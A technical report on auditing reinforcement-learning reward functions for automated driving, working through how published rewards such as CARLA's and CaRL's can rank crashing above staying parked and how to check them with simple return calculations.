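# Checking driving reward functions for misranked policies before automated vehicles are approved

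## What a driving reward function is and how it can rank policies wrongly

Some automated driving systems learn by reinforcement learning. A program drives in a simulator, receives a number after every step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The formula that produces those numbers is the reward function. Its designers intend it to measure how well the program drives, but it sometimes fails to do so.

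The reward function published with CARLA, an open-source simulator for research on town driving, ranks some outcomes wrongly. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, used it to train one of their driving agents. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, later calculated what it gives for whole drives. On a 1 km route, a car that arrives safely earns 1,003 points, a car that drives well for half the route and then crashes earns about 501, and a car that never leaves its parking place earns 0. The reward puts the best outcome first, but it wrongly ranks crashing above staying parked. Nearly all of the 501 points come from the one point given for each metre driven before the crash. The crash itself subtracts almost nothing if damage is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues assume.

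### From one drive to a ranking of policies

A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that chooses the vehicle's action in each situation. (Strictly, it gives a probability to each possible action.) One complete drive under a policy is a trajectory: a sequence of situations and actions, τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …), from start to end. The reward function R looks at one step at a time, meaning the situation, the action and the situation that follows, and returns a number. Adding those numbers over a trajectory gives its return:

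G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The same policy produces different trajectories on different days, because the starting point and the traffic vary and the policy may itself choose at random. What counts in training is therefore the average, the expected return:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

where π is the policy and the expectation runs over all the trajectories it might produce. Nobody can observe J directly. Developers estimate it by running many simulated drives and taking the mean of their returns. Training programs often use a variant in which later rewards count for less: Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, write it as E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1 it is the plain sum again.

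J gives each policy a single number, so any two policies either tie or one ranks higher. A designer who chooses five terms and five weights therefore determines how every pair of policies a network could learn compares, including pairs the designer never considered.

Cost functions and benchmark scores can also rank policies wrongly. Motion planners and controllers usually minimise a cost, and a cost multiplied by −1 is a reward, as Knox and colleagues point out. Researchers also rank planners by benchmark scores, such as the Predictive Driver Model Score in the driving benchmark NAVSIM. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as a combination of collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress.

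### Misranking and training failure

A reward function misranks two policies π₁ and π₂ when π₁ is clearly better by an agreed standard but J(π₁) < J(π₂). The standard need not settle every comparison. People may disagree about whether a brisk driver is better than a slow one, so ranking such a pair either way is not evidence against a reward function. Only pairs that people agree on can count as misranked. Here, they agree mainly because one policy crashes more often, and scenario-based tests can estimate crash rates.

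Under Knox and colleagues' test for single trajectories, people should rate τ₁ below τ₂ exactly when G(τ₁) < G(τ₂), where G is a trajectory's return. One pair that breaks this rule proves that the reward function is flawed. It does not measure how serious the flaw is, although a pair people feel strongly about gives a fair idea. The result also holds for policies, because a policy that always stays parked, or always crashes halfway, has an expected return equal to the return of that one trajectory.

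A training failure differs from misranking because the reward function ranks the two policies correctly, but training has not found the better one. The two faults can look identical to a passenger, but they need different repairs. More training or more varied roads may fix a training failure, while more training under a reward function that misranks policies can make the vehicle better at the behavior the function wrongly favors.

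In the University of Tartu study *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu and tested them on CARLA's routes. In self-play, copies of one policy control the moving vehicles in simulated traffic and learn by driving among one another. The reward deducted points for crossing the stop line at a red light. That line spans only the lane entering the junction, so a car could swing into the oncoming lane, pass beside the line and lose no points. Of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined from one policy, about 16% were of this kind. The reward wrongly ranked this detour above waiting at the light, and the policy correctly learned that ranking.

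The same policies sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn although there was room to finish it. A car that stops there doesn't earn the points for the next waypoint, so the reward function correctly ranked finishing the turn above stopping. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the turns were unlike any on the Tartu map. If so, the problem lies in the training, and changing the reward formula would not be the natural fix.

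Their stop-sign results show why the definition has to mention an agreed standard. The reward had no term for stopping at a stop sign, and it gave 0.00025 points for every tenth of a second at 2.5 m/s or more along the lane. A three-second halt at an empty junction therefore loses 0.0075 points. This is a misranking under CARLA's rules, which require the halt. The Tartu researchers chose this deliberately because the map did not distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs, and they wanted no needless stops. Of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, 62% happened with no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for traffic, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous by any standard.

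The original CARLA agent's failures are harder to attribute to either the reward function or the learning. On the hardest task, driving to a destination among other cars and pedestrians, the agent arrived in 7% of attempts in the town where it had trained, compared with 83% for an agent that imitated recorded drives. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the poor results to the learning. They say that the method is brittle, that they could not run a long search for good settings, and that town driving is harder than the games on which the method had done well. That explanation fits the failure to arrive, because their reward function gives a lot of credit for arriving. But the agent also hit another car every 0.58 km on average, compared with every 3.26 km for the imitator, and the reward function may also be partly responsible for that. The success rate alone cannot show how much the reward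 function and the learning each contributed.

Comparing returns separates the two faults. Knox and colleagues propose taking a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computing the return of both versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward is at fault. Papers often don't give readers the information they need to do this. Of the eight papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely and judged to have hints about how to drive in their rewards, only three reported the returns of their trained policies.

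Good driving by a trained policy is only weak evidence that its reward function ranks policies correctly. Gigaflow, the self-play system that Sisask and colleagues set out to reproduce, ran very few red lights on the same CARLA routes, although they believe its traffic-light reward was much like their own. A reward function that misranks policies can still produce good driving until the map changes or training runs longer.

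### Why the order below the best policy matters

One could argue that the CARLA reward is good enough because it gives its highest return to the drive that arrives safely. A learner that maximised it perfectly would therefore arrive safely every time.

No trained policy drives perfectly. Even Gigaflow, among the strongest results in the field, still had incidents, although it reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between them. Developers are always choosing between policies that fail in different ways, and knowing that a reward function ranks perfect driving first doesn't help them choose.

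Take two such policies, in an example of the author's own that uses the returns from Knox and colleagues and assumes that every drive ends in one of their three ways. The bold policy arrives on 90% of its drives and crashes halfway on the other 10%. The cautious policy also arrives on 90%, and on the other 10% it judges conditions too difficult and stays parked. Their expected returns under the CARLA reward are:

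- bold: 0.9 × 1,003 + 0.1 × 501 = 952.8
- cautious: 0.9 × 1,003 + 0.1 × 0 = 902.7

The two policies differ only on the difficult tenth of drives, where the reward function gives 50 points for crashing. A flawless policy would beat both with a score of 1,003, but that doesn't help a developer who must choose between these two.

Training consists of such choices. Knox and colleagues describe many learning algorithms as repeating two steps: estimate J for the current policy or for several, then use the estimate to move to a new one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method now common for driving models, samples several trajectories for the same scene and reinforces each according to how its reward compares with the rest of the group. If a group contains a standstill and a crash after good progress, but no safe arrival, a reward like CARLA's pushes the policy towards the crash.

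The vehicle may still choose actions by score after training ends. Some systems generate a set of candidate trajectories and drive the one with the highest score. Yang and colleagues note that this helps only if the set contains a good candidate. When every candidate is poor, the choice depends entirely on how the scoring formula ranks poor trajectories.

### Where driving rewards are in use

Hand-written rewards are very common in academic work. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers on the CARLA simulator alone.

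The largest training runs use self-play. Apple researchers presented Gigaflow in 2025, and according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) it accumulated 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in ten days. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues have since released an open version that matches its benchmark performance (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*). In these systems, each simulated driver receives its own random set of reward weights, which the network takes as an input. Some drivers therefore avoid collisions above all else, while others give them little weight. Some of these sets of weights misrank policies by design, so that the other drivers have to cope with bad driving. The reward that matters for approval has its weights fixed at the values the real vehicle will use.

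Policies trained this way usually take as input a clean list of positions and speeds, which a real car does not have. Rowe and colleagues therefore train a teacher on the reward, then train a second network to copy the teacher's trajectories from camera images. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) takes a similar approach, using recordings of real driving to set up simulated traffic situations but not training the system to copy the human drivers' trajectories. The camera network is not trained on the reward function directly, but it copies behavior that the reward selected. An auditor who examines only the final network's training objective will therefore find an imitation loss and may miss the reward function.

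Developers also use rewards after imitation learning. They typically train an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path, on human drives first and then refine it in a second stage called post-training, often with reinforcement learning. Some use a benchmark score such as NAVSIM's directly as the reward, and others write their own weighted terms. Yang and colleagues found that the weights are usually hand-tuned, and they warn that a policy can raise its combined score by exploiting one easy component without driving any better.

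Companies are supplying tools for the same step. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced AlpaGym, a framework for training robotaxi models on the consequences of their own simulated actions. NVIDIA explains that users define their own reward functions from measurements the simulator provides. In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) described simulation with reacting traffic as essential for reinforcement learning. Waymo also runs a separate AI critic that looks for undesirable driving, so that the driving model is not "grading its own homework". The critic is a sensible precaution, but its scores also rank behaviour, so someone has to check those rankings too.

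### The survey by Knox and colleagues

The CARLA figures above come from the most systematic examination of published driving rewards. W. Bradley Knox and four co-authors, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, circulated it in 2021 and published the journal version in 2023. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues devoted to driving. They studied ten of these closely, chosen arbitrarily, and wrote to the papers' authors for missing details. They had enough information for nine of the ten to compare a crash with staying parked, and seven of those nine rewards ranked the crash higher.

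From this work came eight sanity checks. Each looks for one kind of fault:

1. The reward includes hints about how to drive (reward shaping), and nothing guarantees that the hints are harmless.
2. People agree that one trajectory is better than another, and the reward has them the other way round.
3. The crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same return, the indifference point, is higher than people would accept.
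4. Trained policies show a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward encourages, a loophole.
5. An outcome that people care about, such as the passengers' comfort, has no term in the formula.
6. Two terms measure the same outcome, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both count the dented door.
7. The designers tuned the reward by trial and error until their own training runs looked good.
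8. The published description omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor or the rule that ends a drive.

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a problem in the reward itself, and failing any of the last four as a warning that calls for a closer look.

The sample is small, and its 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research prototypes. One of the ten studied closely concerned a racing video game, where a crash matters less. The result of seven in nine therefore can't be used to estimate how many rewards in use today would fail. The checks are less dated, since most of them need little beyond the formula and some arithmetic. Judged by CARLA's traffic rules, the Tartu reward of 2026 has two of the eight faults. It has a loophole, which is the gap beside the red-light line, and it is missing a term for stop signs.

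## Writing down everything that decides the ranking

Changing the time step, discount factor or rule for ending a drive can swap two drives in a ranking, even if the reward formula stays the same. An auditor's first task is therefore to write all of these down, but published papers rarely make that easy. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and termination rules.

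The record needs:

- every term, with its formula and units
- every weight, and any schedule that changes it during training
- the length of a time step, and how often the policy chooses an action
- the discount factor
- the time limit, and what happens to a drive that reaches it
- the events that end a drive, and the reward given at that moment
- the simulator's definition of each event, such as a collision

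The rules for which collisions count are easy to overlook. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies in two simulators. In CARLA, a collision counts against their car even when another car hits it from behind. In nuPlan, which uses recorded real traffic, they ignored collisions that happened while their car was standing still. Being hit from behind while stopped can therefore end a drive in CARLA but go unpenalized in nuPlan.

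### A worked record

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, for example, gives a fairly complete record of its self-play reward, which is a weighted sum of nine terms. The table shows the version with fixed weights, which the author converted into points per 0.1-second step, with speeds in m/s.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1, once |
| Collision | −(3 + 0.1 × speed), once |
| Leaving the road | −3, once |
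| Comfort | −0.05 for each of three limits exceeded |
| Facing or driving against the lane's direction | up to −0.0025 × (1 + speed) |
| Distance from the lane's centre | about −0.00038 per metre |
| Driving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | up to +0.00025 |
| Reversing | −0.0005 |
| Moving at all (a small time cost) | −0.0000025 |

A drive ends when the car reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road.

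The trade-offs are easy to calculate once everything is in the same unit. One step of braking harder than 3 m/s² cancels 200 steps, or 20 seconds, of the reward for moving along the lane. Spending six seconds above one comfort limit loses 3 points, as much as driving off the road.

The conversion also shows that the terms respond differently to a change in the time step. The formula multiplies the smaller lane and speed terms by the length of the step, so they stay the same per second if someone changes it. It doesn't do this for the comfort term, so halving the step to 0.05 seconds would double the penalty for a second of hard braking and leave the reward for a second of driving unchanged.

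### What the usual terms leave out

Most driving rewards contain terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, in some combination. The simplest safety term is a fixed collision penalty:

r = −x if the car collides, and 0 otherwise

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that this formula penalises a minor bump at low speed as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Interpreting x also requires knowing the other terms. One reward in the survey by Knox and colleagues subtracts 10 points for a collision but gives up to 5 points for speed every 0.1 seconds. Driving at 5 m/s offsets the penalty in about two steps, although the crash also ends the drive.

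A second kind of penalty grows with speed:

r = −x(v² + 0.5)

LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds, uses this formula with x = 1,000 and the speed v in m/s. The penalty is 1,500 points for a collision at 1 m/s and 100,500 for one at 10 m/s. The car's speed is a sensible stand-in for severity, and simulators and real cars can both measure it. But the formula uses no other information about the collision, so at a given speed, hitting a wall gets the same penalty as hitting a fast oncoming car, and hitting a person gets the same penalty as hitting a post.

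Neither penalty distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass. Designers who want that distinction often use time to collision (TTC), the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 m behind another and gaining on it at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds. The usual term is:

r = f(TTC) if TTC is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here f is either a constant penalty or one that grows as TTC shrinks, for example −1/TTC. This misses tailgating, because at equal speeds the gap isn't closing and TTC isn't finite, even at a distance of 2 m. The term also depends on a forecast of what everyone will do next. Jaeger and colleagues, for instance, assume constant speeds for one second and check whether any vehicles would overlap. The term doesn't penalize the crash itself, so the 2024 review recommends combining it with a collision penalty that depends on severity.

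Progress is hard to define. Speed and distance travelled are easy to measure at every step, but a car can earn points for both while driving away from its destination. Measuring distance along the planned route fixes that problem but still gives every metre the same value. Knox and colleagues show why that is wrong by comparing two car services. One always drops its passengers exactly halfway. The other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both have the same expected progress, but the researchers would certainly choose the second for their own commutes.

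Comfort terms usually penalise strong acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or large steering angles. Nine of the publications in the 2024 review have no comfort term, and two others penalise hard braking, which may be needed to prevent a crash. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* includes a policy trained without a comfort term, using a reward that covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. This policy scored between 24 and 30 out of 100 for comfort, while a rule-based planner that follows its lane scored above 93. The two differ in more than their objectives, but training does not encourage smooth driving when the reward ignores it.

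Traffic-rule terms mostly cover staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit. Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward in their review that enforced the limit strictly. The penalty always depended on how far the vehicle exceeded the limit, so a policy could gain by speeding if the other rewards outweighed the penalty. They also found no mechanism for relaxing a rule when there is good reason, such as crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry.

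An auditor should also compare the reward's terms with a list of outcomes written without looking at the formula. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. An outcome with no term of its own doesn't affect the reward unless another term happens to cover it.

The opposite fault is to count one outcome twice. The reward with the 10-point collision penalty gives points for speed and also subtracts 0.1 points per step to encourage a quick arrival. Because the two terms overlap, neither weight alone shows the full incentive to arrive quickly. Deleting one of two overlapping terms isn't always right, because each may measure something the other doesn't, as when a collision penalty covers injuries to people and repair costs cover wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision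 penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects and damage to the car, then removing the last part if repair costs already include it.

### Ways of combining the terms

Most rewards in the 2024 review add their terms without explicit weights, so the choice of units acts as a weighting. For example, measuring speed in km/h instead of m/s makes a speed term count 3.6 times as much. A weighted sum makes the weights explicit, but someone still has to set them, by hand or by fitting them to recorded expert driving. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit and need no separate weights.

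Adding up the reward terms guarantees that a drive that is better on one term and no worse on any other gets the higher return. But safety does not necessarily come first, because enough progress can outweigh any fixed penalty.

A reward function can multiply the progress reward by factors between 0 and 1, one for each kind of bad driving. A violation can then never increase the reward for a step, and a factor of 0 cancels that step's progress reward. This guarantee applies only to individual steps, so a long drive with some violations can still earn a higher total reward than a short, clean one.

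A **strict priority order**, also called a lexicographic order, compares drives on the most important objective first and uses the next objective only to break ties. No set of weights can reproduce this when the terms vary continuously, because a comfort difference can outweigh a small enough safety difference, however large the weight on safety.

A lexicographic order uses the next objective only to break ties, and ties almost never happen. Applied to crash rates, it ranks a parked car above every car that has any chance of crashing, without ever considering progress. Designers therefore treat any crash rate below a set threshold as good enough and let the next objective decide among the policies that meet it. Setting the threshold is then a moral judgment about how much crash risk to accept, as setting the collision penalty is in a weighted sum, so the threshold belongs in the record for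 the same reason.

A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order, which gives some pairs of rules a priority but not others. Each rule has a number for how badly a drive violates it. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule it violates less. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above both lane keeping and comfort, which have no order between them. A drive that crosses a line to avoid a collision then ranks above one that stays in lane and crashes. If neither drive crashes, but one crosses a line and the other brakes sharply, the rulebook leaves them unranked. This suits an audit because people may not agree on how to rank such a pair either.

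Most learning algorithms need a single number, though, and converting a rulebook into one loses the guarantee. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) does this by arranging its objectives in levels and giving level i the weight βⁱ⁻¹, with β below 1. Progress and driving risk share the first level, closeness to the lane's centre and to the desired speed are on the second, and comfort is on the third. If β were 0.5, losing 0.1 on the first level would lower the total by 0.1, while gaining a full point on comfort would raise it by 0.25. A policy that made this trade would score higher, even though comfort is two levels lower.

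They put progress so high because the policy might learn to stay where it is if progress had the lowest weight, as it often does in rulebooks. At intersections without traffic lights, their reward led to 21% fewer collisions on average than the rewards they compared it with. This is evidence that the terms are useful, but the levels are only a way of choosing weights. The penalties for how an episode ends also show this. The penalty for a collision is between 0.5 and 1 times a common weight, depending on speed, while the penalty for leaving the road is always 1 times that weight. The reward therefore penalizes swerving onto an empty verge more than any collision below top speed.

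| Method | Order it guarantees | Order it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or weighted sum | Better on one term and no worse on the others ranks higher | Safe before fast |
| Multiplication by factors | A violation never raises the reward for a step | A short clean drive above a long one with violations |
| Strict priority | Any difference on the top objective decides | Everything below it, unless the top objective ties |
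| Rulebook | Higher-priority rules decide wherever the rules have an order | Trade-offs between rules without an order |

### The CaRL reward

Jaeger and colleagues built the clearest recent example of a multiplicative reward. At each step it gives:

rₜ = RCₜ × ∏pₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route completed during the step, so a whole route is worth at most 100 points. The factors pₜ penalise bad driving that does not end the drive. One falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it. Another falls from 1 to 0 as the car moves from the centre of its lane to the marking. Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets a factor to 0. A low time to collision halves the reward, and violations of six comfort limits can together halve it again.

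For example, a car doing 10 m/s on a 1 km route completes 0.1% of it in a 0.1-second step. If it is 4 km/h over the limit and exceeds two of the comfort limits, it earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.83, or about 0.04 points instead of 0.1.

Six events end the drive: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest. The main penalty for crashing is therefore the loss of the points the car could still have earned, which depends on where the crash happens. A crash reduces the score by 101 points at the start of the route, but by only 2 when 1% of the route is left.

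As the designers intended, the best possible drive under the reward is also the best possible drive under CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions. As with the original CARLA reward, this determines only which drive ranks first. A car that crashes halfway still earns about 49 points, while one that never sets off earns 0.

The CaRL training experiments tested a different question, whether a policy can learn from such a simple reward. They compared the CaRL reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA planner. The Roach reward adds up terms for being close to a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate. Both policies were trained with the same algorithm, which updates the network from batches of recorded steps. With batches of 256, the Roach reward produced a Driving Score of 34 and the CaRL reward 21. With batches of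 1,024, the Roach score fell to 2 and the CaRL score rose to 38. The policy trained on the Roach reward had learned not to drive at all on many routes, where it still received reward for position and heading.

Larger batches make it practical to train on far more data, and with 300 million steps CaRL reached a Driving Score of 64. This was 42 points above Roach as published and 2 above the best policy trained by imitation, though a rule-based planner with inside knowledge of the test scenarios scored 73. These are strong results for a simple reward, but an auditor can't learn much from them about how well the reward ranks imperfect drives, because the Driving Score has the same structure and would make many of the same mistakes.

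### Time steps, discounts and endings

A small penalty per step is a common way to discourage dawdling. Suppose a reward subtracts 0.1 points every 0.1 seconds and 100 points for a collision, which ends the drive. If a stationary obstacle blocks the road, waiting behind it for two minutes takes 1,200 steps and loses 120 points. Driving into it loses 100, so the reward ranks the crash higher, even though neither penalty looks unreasonable on its own. The same happens for any wait longer than 100 seconds. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues describes this failure in general terms, and the numbers here are this report's own.

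That calculation leaves out discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so even an endless wait loses only 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points. Crashing at once still loses 100. Discounting therefore corrects the ranking, placing waiting above crashing, without any change to the reward's terms or weights.

Discounting can also make a distant crash count for too little. A crash 30 seconds away is 300 steps away, and 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so the penalty of 100 counts as 5 points when the car decides. That is roughly the number of points lost by waiting seven seconds. Often this does no harm, because the discounted penalty grows as the crash approaches and the car can still brake. It matters for decisions that are hard to undo, such as setting off in thick fog.

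The discount factor means nothing without the time step. Knox and colleagues list both for the rewards they studied, and the author has calculated from them how much of a penalty 30 seconds away still counts:

| Reward | Interval between discounts | Discount factor | Share that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive, for crowds | 0.1 s | 1 | 100% |
| Huegle and colleagues, for lane changes | 2 s | 0.99 | 86% |
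| Chen and colleagues, for town driving | 0.4 s | 0.99 | 47% |
| The original CARLA reward | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 5% |
| CIRL, for town driving | 0.1 s | 0.9 | practically 0% |

Three of the five have the same discount factor but very different horizons. The CARLA row is partly guesswork, because the paper doesn't give the time step and its first author only suspects that the discount factor was 0.99.

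The safest way to compare drives is to calculate their returns both with and without discounting. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, which they regard as a device that helps the algorithm learn and not as part of what people want from a drive with a beginning and an end. Undiscounted returns are right for judging whether the reward expresses the task, but the policy learns from discounted returns. If the two calculations put a pair of drives in a different order, the discount factor is deciding the ranking. CaRL's reward formula gives no bonus for arriving sooner, so Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to favor earlier arrival.

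Endings need the same care. Ending a drive early avoids further losses when most steps lose points, but gives up gains when most steps earn them. Time limits are the most ambiguous case, because some are part of the task and others exist only to keep the simulation short. LeTS-Drive stops a drive after 120 seconds and then learns nothing from it. *Balancing Progress and Safety* ends such drives without a penalty, to avoid discouraging necessary waiting. Another reward in the survey subtracts 50 points for running out of time, 50 for a collision and only 10 for running a red light, and each of these ends the drive. Under those penalties alone, running out of time is as bad as a collision, and a car about to run out of time at a red light scores higher by driving through it.

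Jaeger and colleagues moved CaRL to nuPlan, where every simulation lasts exactly 15 seconds. A car that had completed its route had no reward left to lose, and the policies drove aggressively. They added a survival bonus worth 60 of the 100 points and scaled the original reward down to 40. By the author's calculation, ignoring the soft penalties, a car that survives without making progress now earns 60 points, while one that crashes halfway through both the route and the simulation earns just under 50. The bonus was meant to handle a quirk of the simulator, but it also reversed the ranking of crashing and staying put.

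### Reward shaping

Designers use reward shaping, which adds hints such as a reward for staying near the middle of the lane, because outcomes come late. A car rewarded only at the end of a ten-minute drive has little to learn from.

Hints are dangerous because they can change the ranking of policies. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used such hints, known as shaping, and two more arguably did. The hints included not changing lanes, steering straight, overtaking and keeping the indicators off. Most of these are usually good advice, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving over to give more room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight shaped rewards closely. None of the papers presenting them separated the hints from the real objective or discussed whether the hints were safe, and only two acknowledged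 using shaping.

There is a way to add hints without changing the order. Ng, Harada and Russell published it in 1999 as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives each situation a number for how promising it is. Every step then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before the step, s′ the one after it and γ the discount factor used in training. Over a whole drive of n steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

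total extra reward = γⁿΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

If Φ is 0 in every situation that ends a drive, only −Φ(first situation) is left. A policy can't influence where it starts, so all policies lose the same amount on average. The whole ranking therefore stays the same, not just which policy is best.

The condition on endings is easy to miss, and CARLA's progress term shows its effect. Let Φ be the number of metres covered so far, with no discounting. Each step then earns the metres gained, which is how the CARLA reward treats progress. On the 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway has collected 500 points. True potential-based shaping would set Φ to 0 at the crash, so the final step would subtract all 500 points. A safe arrival would lose its 1,000 points in the same way. The shaping term would therefore guide learning along the road without adding to either total, and a separate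 reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing would decide the order. CARLA's reward never subtracts the points, so the crashed car keeps its 500.

For each term that looks like a hint, an auditor can ask the designers for the potential function, its value at every kind of ending (including a time limit, if the algorithm treats that as a real end) and the discount factor γ in the formula. If the designers have no potential function, the term is part of the reward, and every comparison of drives has to include it. If they have one, the auditor should leave the shaping term out and compare drives on the remaining terms, because shaping doesn't cancel properly in undiscounted totals when γ is below 1.

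### Tuning by trial and error

The last thing to record is how the numbers were chosen. Eight of the author teams in the survey described their process to Knox and colleagues, and it was much the same for all eight. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

Tuning reward weights by trial and error catches gross errors, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no spectacular failures in the published policies. But it selects weights that give good results with one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. The final training run is often longer than the trial runs, so the policy may find ways of earning points that didn't emerge in the trials.

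Booth, Knox and colleagues tested the practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their computational experiments confirmed that a reward function can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with those but may work poorly with others. They also found overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards. The experts tended to judge how good each action was in its situation, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole task. Judged that way, the waiting car's penalty of 0.1 points per step looks harmless, but it adds up to 120 points over 1,200 steps.

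In CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues sought the highest possible nuPlan score by replacing some of the reward's penalty factors with added terms, in the same proportions as the benchmark, and doubling the training data. The score rose by about 2.5 points. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward made the driving worse because policies settled into standing still. Policies can easily escape this behavior in nuPlan, where the car starts each simulation already moving at the recorded human driver's speed. Someone who had tuned the reward only in nuPlan would not have known about the problem.

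The choice of test roads matters in the same way. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a reward function is only evidence of what its designer wanted and should be read in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Those situations are hard to choose well. In the driving experiments of *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the automated car crashed on a road with only two other cars, although such roads were easy by a simple measure of difficulty.

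Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune hints freely if they keep them separate from the real objective, and they may change the objective when a policy's behaviour reveals something new about what they want. To distinguish these cases from tuning for results, an auditor needs the earlier versions of the reward and, for each change, the reason, algorithm, training length and scenarios behind it. An auditor learns more from a note that the collision penalty went from 100 to 20 "because the car would not move" than from the final formula alone.

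## Comparing the reward's order with the order people agree on

Once the reward and its settings are on paper, an auditor can test its ranking with a calculator, before anyone trains a policy. The test uses two drives that people rank without hesitation:

1. Choose a route with a fixed start and destination, and a normal speed for it.
2. Describe the parked trajectory. The car stays in its space until the time limit or another rule ends the drive.
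3. Describe the crash trajectory. The car leaves the same space, drives well for half the route and then collides.
4. Add up every term for both drives, including whatever the reward gives at the end. The parked car should have the higher return.
5. Do the same for a safe arrival, which should come out above both.

Knox and colleagues applied this comparison to published driving rewards. They presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would rather leave a car idle than send it into a certain collision. They didn't poll anyone, and a poll seems unnecessary for this pair.

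### The CARLA reward, line by line

The original CARLA reward has five terms. Knox and colleagues assume a 1 km route and a final speed of 60 km/h. For the crash, they also assume that damage is total and that the car has completely left its lane.

| Term | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per metre of progress | +500 | 0 | +1,000 |
| 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained | +3 | 0 | +3 |
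| −0.00002 × collision damage, from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 × share of the car on the pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 × share of the car in the oncoming lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Return** | **501** | **0** | **1,003** |

Under the assumed damage scale, the reward penalizes leaving the lane 100,000 times as heavily as destroying the car. If damage instead meant the car's momentum at impact, a 1,500 kg car crashing at 60 km/h would register about 25,000 units, which would reduce the reward by half a point. The crash would rank below parking only if damage reached about 25 million units.

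The length of the route doesn't matter either. A car that reaches 60 km/h gains 3 points for its speed and loses 2 for leaving the lane, so it scores higher than the parked car even without the progress term. Discounting doesn't correct the order. At a steady 60 km/h, with 0.1-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the progress term is worth about 158 points for the crash and 166 for the arrival, so the parked car is still last and the difference between crashing and arriving almost disappears.

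### Results for nine published rewards

The table lists nine rewards, seven of which the survey counted as failures. It leaves out the tenth reward that Knox and colleagues studied closely, which is for a lane-changing task where a collision appears to be impossible. The returns are theirs, apart from one correction, and can be compared only within a row.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Ranked higher |
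|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive, for crowds | −2,342 | −120 | Parked |
| Junctions with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | Parked |
| Original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | Crash |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | Crash |
| CIRL, for town driving | 16,900 | 0 | Crash |
| Motorway driving | about 670 | 0 | Crash |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | Crash |
| Town driving towards a rule-based target speed | 599 | 25 | Crash |
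| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | Crash |

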